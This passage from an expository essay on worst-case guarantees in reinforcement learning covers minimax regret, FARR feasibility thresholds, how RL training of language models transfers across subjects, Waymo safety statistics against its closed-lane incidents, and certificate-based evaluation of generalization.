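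This also weakens Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. For agents that cannot see the level, the theorem adds to ε the smallest possible maximum regret minus the unavoidable regret in the deployment levels. If deployment contains only ordinary mazes, this added term is 1 − 0 = 1. The theorem then guarantees a reward within 1 of the best possible, but the guarantee is empty because the best possible reward is only 0.9.

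Beukman and colleagues propose ReMiDi, a method that refines a minimax regret policy in stages. It first finds such a policy and fixes its behaviour for every history of observations and actions that can occur in the levels the adversary chose. It then minimizes the largest regret in the remaining levels by changing the policy only for other histories. In theory, the stages continue until the adversary has chosen every level. The overall maximum regret never rises, and each stage either lowers the largest regret in the remaining levels or leaves it unchanged.

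In one of their tests, the agent chooses among 64 levers, one of which is correct. Sometimes it can see which one. When it can't, it has to guess, and the rewards and penalties are ten times as large. Guessing has an average regret of about 19.7, while the largest regret with a visible answer is 2. Level replay therefore trained almost entirely on levels with hidden answers. It did as well as ReMiDi on those, with a success rate of about 1 in 64. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi always chose the correct lever, while level replay's policy was still effectively random.

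Beukman and colleagues found a similar difference with simulated robots. Some levels required the robot to walk forward, and others required a particular action without showing the robot which one. On the walking levels, a simulated cheetah trained with ReMiDi scored 321, compared with −19 for one trained with level replay and −16 for one trained with a maximin adversary.

The researchers designed these tests to contain unavoidable regret, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well in every level. Another is that inaccurate estimates of regret can keep the adversary from settling on levels where regret is unavoidable, so better estimates could make the problem more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing which histories can occur in which levels. The researchers could compute this exactly in their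 test environments, but this may not be possible in a complex simulator.

### Keeping the adversary to feasible levels

A designer who wants a high worst-case reward, rather than low regret, can keep the maximin rule but restrict the adversary. In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) call a level feasible if some policy can earn at least λ there, where λ is a threshold the designer chooses. Their method, FARR, heavily penalizes the adversary for choosing an infeasible level and otherwise rewards it for lowering the agent's reward.

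They illustrate it with a small platform surrounded by lava. The agent has to find a hidden goal and loses 1 point per step for up to 20 steps. Stepping into lava ends the episode with a penalty of 15 points, even if the goal is there. A maximin adversary always puts the goal in the lava. The agent then learns to jump in at once, because searching the platform until time runs out would lose it 20 points. Training on random goals leads to the same behaviour, since most of the possible positions are in lava. With λ = −10, only goals on the platform are feasible, and FARR trains the agent to search for them.

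After training, Lanier and colleagues measured worst-case reward directly by running each policy in every feasible level on the platform and recording its lowest average reward. They did the same for three simulated robots pushed by random forces, using the feasible settings from a grid of 121. FARR had a higher worst-case reward than the maximin adversary in every test. Regret-based training did worse than FARR on the platform and in most of the robot tests, but it was also suitable at one setting of λ for each of two robots, and random training was suitable in one of those cases. An adversary that looks for high regret does not necessarily find the feasible levels with the lowest reward.

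These measurements cover only small sets of levels. FARR has to train a separate agent on each candidate level to find out whether the level is feasible, and its adversary finds candidates by random search. Lanier and colleagues list this search as a limitation, and it would be much harder in a simulator with many adjustable parts.

The choice of λ is a linking assumption. If λ is too high, the adversary leaves out difficult levels that the agent will meet after deployment, so the guarantee does not cover them. If λ is too low, the original problem partly returns. With λ = 0.2, if the best possible reward on one level is 0.2, then a policy that earns 0.2 on every level is optimal.

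*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to tasks where the agent only has to avoid failure. In its driving example, a maximin adversary could combine an extreme snowstorm with a high starting speed, making loss of traction certain. Training only on such cases would keep the agent from learning to drive in good weather. The paper therefore looks for a single policy that stays safe in the largest possible set of conditions. That set is not known in advance, and misjudging it in either direction can harm training. If training wrongly treats heavy rain as infeasible, the agent may get no practice in rain it could have learned to handle.

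## What tests and deployment records can show about new domains

The methods in the previous section work only if a simulator can produce every level the agent will meet. No simulator can produce every question people will ask a language model, or every road a driverless car will take. The designers of these systems train on the domains they have and learn about the rest from tests and use.

### Language models trained on several subjects

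A language model is a neural network that generates text. Developers first train it to imitate a large body of existing text, then often train it further with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Each problem is a one-step task, as in classification, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Each subject, such as mathematics or programming, counts as a domain.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, write the usual objective as a weighted average. The policy should maximize

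the sum of μ_d × R^d(π) over the training subjects d,

where μ_d is the share of training that goes to subject d, and the shares add up to 1. A high score in one subject can therefore make up for a low score in another.

With Wald's least favorable weights, this average would match the maximin objective for the training subjects, but finding those weights means giving more weight to the subjects with the lowest reward. Yang and colleagues' method, transfer-aware curriculum (TAC), instead gives more weight to subjects where the model currently gets some answers right and some wrong, and to subjects whose training steps change the model in directions that also help the other subjects.

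They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on up to 1,000 problems from each of six subjects. They then tested it on new problems from 14 benchmarks (standard test sets) in the same subjects. Averaging the benchmarks within each subject gives these accuracies:

| | Before training | Equal weights | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the six subjects | 17.8% | 31.8% | 33.9% |
| Lowest subject (logic) | 0.6% | 13% | 18% |
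| Lowest benchmark (ARC-AGI) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

TAC raised the lowest subject score along with the mean, although its objective does not include the minimum. But the logic score is an average of 34.7% on zebra puzzles, where the solver deduces who owns what from a list of clues, and 1.4% on ARC-AGI, where the solver finds the rule behind a few coloured grids. The worst-case score is therefore 18% if logic counts as one domain and 1.4% if it counts as two.

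All these subjects were part of the training, so Yang and colleagues also trained the model on one subject at a time to measure transfer to subjects left out. Training on tables raised accuracy by 14.6 percentage points in "simulation", where the model works out the inputs or outputs of short programs. Training on mathematics raised it by only 5.0 points.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found less transfer when they compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others. The worst model, trained on finance, lost 27.9 points in other subjects.

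The averages are an unreliable summary because the results vary so much. Twelve of the 18 models lost accuracy outside their training subjects, but eight also lost accuracy in those subjects. Without the two largest gains, the average change in the training subjects would be slightly negative.

A controlled experiment by Hu and colleagues gives clearer evidence. They trained three copies of one model with the same settings, each on 40,000 problems from a single area: mathematics, programming, or subjects that depend more on knowledge. None of the three improved significantly outside its own area. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere, because a drop on knowledge questions outweighed an improvement in programming. When they started from a different model, however, mathematics training added 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere.

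After reinforcement learning, the finance model scored 48.4% on checking facts against tables, 4.8% on law and 1.3% on medicine, all lower than before. The mean of the three is 18.2%, far above the lowest score. The medical benchmark asks for a yes, no or maybe, so guessing should get about a third of the answers right. The model probably gave most of its answers in a form the grading program could not accept. Such a failure lowers the worst-case reward as much as ignorance of medicine would.

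These subjects were new only to the reinforcement learning stage. The models had almost certainly been trained on medical and legal text earlier, so these tests are milder than the case of the code C valve, about which the controller had no information.

### A strong average and a closed lane

The worst-case objective applies to any policy, however it was produced, including the software that drives Waymo's taxis. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figure of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. According to Waymo, its cars had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

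Independent researchers found a similar reduction in an earlier and smaller record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

The worst city differs between the two analyses. In Waymo's figures, injury crashes fell most in San Francisco (90%) and least in Los Angeles (65%). IIHS found reductions of 35% in San Francisco and 71% in Los Angeles, and a crash rate 4% above the human rate in Austin, where the sample was small. The city figures count different kinds of crashes over different periods, so both rankings may be correct.

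On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to drive around police cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company told Sataua that these incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

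The average is compatible with the failure for three reasons. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets, and its human benchmark excludes freeways. The comparison also counts crashes, so it leaves out a car that drives into a closure without hitting anything. Finally, even a disastrous failure can have little effect on an average if the situation is rare enough. Suppose one mile in a million contained a situation missing from the record so far, and the car injured someone every time. Its rate would rise from 0.67 to 1.67 injury crashes per million miles, still 56% below the human rate.

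*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, all without a collision or injury, according to the company. The absence of collisions is only weak evidence that the closures were safe for the cars to enter. If each incident had carried an independent 20% risk of a collision, there would still have been about a 9% chance of no collisions in all 11.

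*Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) describes 13 construction-zone incidents in April and May. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the cars may have failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Better recognition would fix only the first problem. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but the California regulator found that cars kept entering active construction zones. The same may have happened with school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the cases in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped buses came after the company said it had deployed a remedy.

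Waymo can also make D_all smaller, an option that most of the theory ignores. If its taxis stay off freeways, they cannot enter a closed freeway lane, even though the policy has not improved. The company similarly suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas in May because of extreme weather, after some cars had driven into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). Such restrictions work only for conditions that the operator can recognize in time to avoid.

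The policy also changes. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles. A series of policies drove the 270 million miles, and the one on the road today drove only some of them.

### Certificates of correct generalization

Counting successes is slow and does not show where an agent went wrong. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) propose checking every step of the agent's path instead. Their method applies to tasks where the agent must reach a goal without entering an unsafe state, such as a collision.

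The tasks must form a sequence in which a fixed rule turns each task into the next. For example, a car has to drive around an obstacle, and its starting point and goal both move one unit to the left with each new task. The dynamics and the unsafe states stay the same, and each action has only one possible result.

A certificate is a function C(s, i) that gives a number to each state s in task i. It has to meet four conditions for a set of demonstration paths:

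1. C is never negative at a safe state on a demonstration path.
2. C falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the path reaches the goal.
3. C is higher at the goal of one task than at the start of the next.
4. C is negative at every unsafe state.

Suppose a certificate C starts at 5 on a demonstration path and falls by at least 0.5 per step. C cannot drop below 0 on the path, so the path must reach the goal within 10 steps. The path also cannot pass through an unsafe state, because C would be negative there. Subramanian and colleagues use this argument to prove that if a certificate exists, every demonstration path succeeds. The theorem does not cover paths that other agents take in new tasks.

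To build a certificate, they use a planner to generate collisions and successful paths in the first few tasks. They then train a neural network to output C, penalizing each violation of the four conditions. Training reduces the violations but is not guaranteed to eliminate them.

Researchers evaluate an agent by running it in later tasks and calculating the percentage of states on its path that violate the certificate's conditions. In tests with simulated cars and robot arms, the certificate came from four or five tasks, and the agents were then tested on 6 to 15 new ones. Agents with fewer violations solved more of the new tasks. This is partly because the scoring rule counts every step after a collision as a violation. Violations before a collision are more informative because they can show when the agent stopped making progress.

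The certificate C must also generalize, because the network learned it from the early tasks and it must give sensible values in the later ones. The linking assumption that makes this plausible is that the tasks share structure. A closed lane would break that assumption, because a stretch of road that was safe in every demonstration would now be unsafe. The certificate could then count a drive through the construction zone as progress. Subramanian and colleagues list the need for representative demonstrations as a limitation.

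### Refuting a guarantee and establishing one

Because worst-case reward is a minimum, one domain with a low average reward can refute a claimed guarantee, but one failed run usually can't. Suppose a developer claims a success rate of at least 90% in every domain. If the claim is true, the chance that three independent runs in a given domain all fail is at most 0.1%, so three failures are strong evidence against it. But a tester who tries 100 domains has up to a 10% chance of seeing three failures in at least one of them by luck, and should run the policy again in that domain before rejecting the claim.

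Deployment records can refute some claims more easily than others. The 11 incidents refute a claim that Waymo's cars never enter closed lanes. Testing a claim that they handle 99% of closures correctly would also require knowing how many closures they handled correctly.

Good results cannot establish a guarantee in the same way. If a policy passes in all n randomly sampled domains, then with confidence 1 − δ the fraction of bad domains is at most ln(1/δ)/n, but this doesn't limit how bad they are. Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so another 270 million miles on the same streets would not measure the crash rate in snow. A promise about safety in snow would need either driving in snow or an assumption linking it to the conditions already tested, for example about how well the tyres grip and what the sensors can detect through falling snow.
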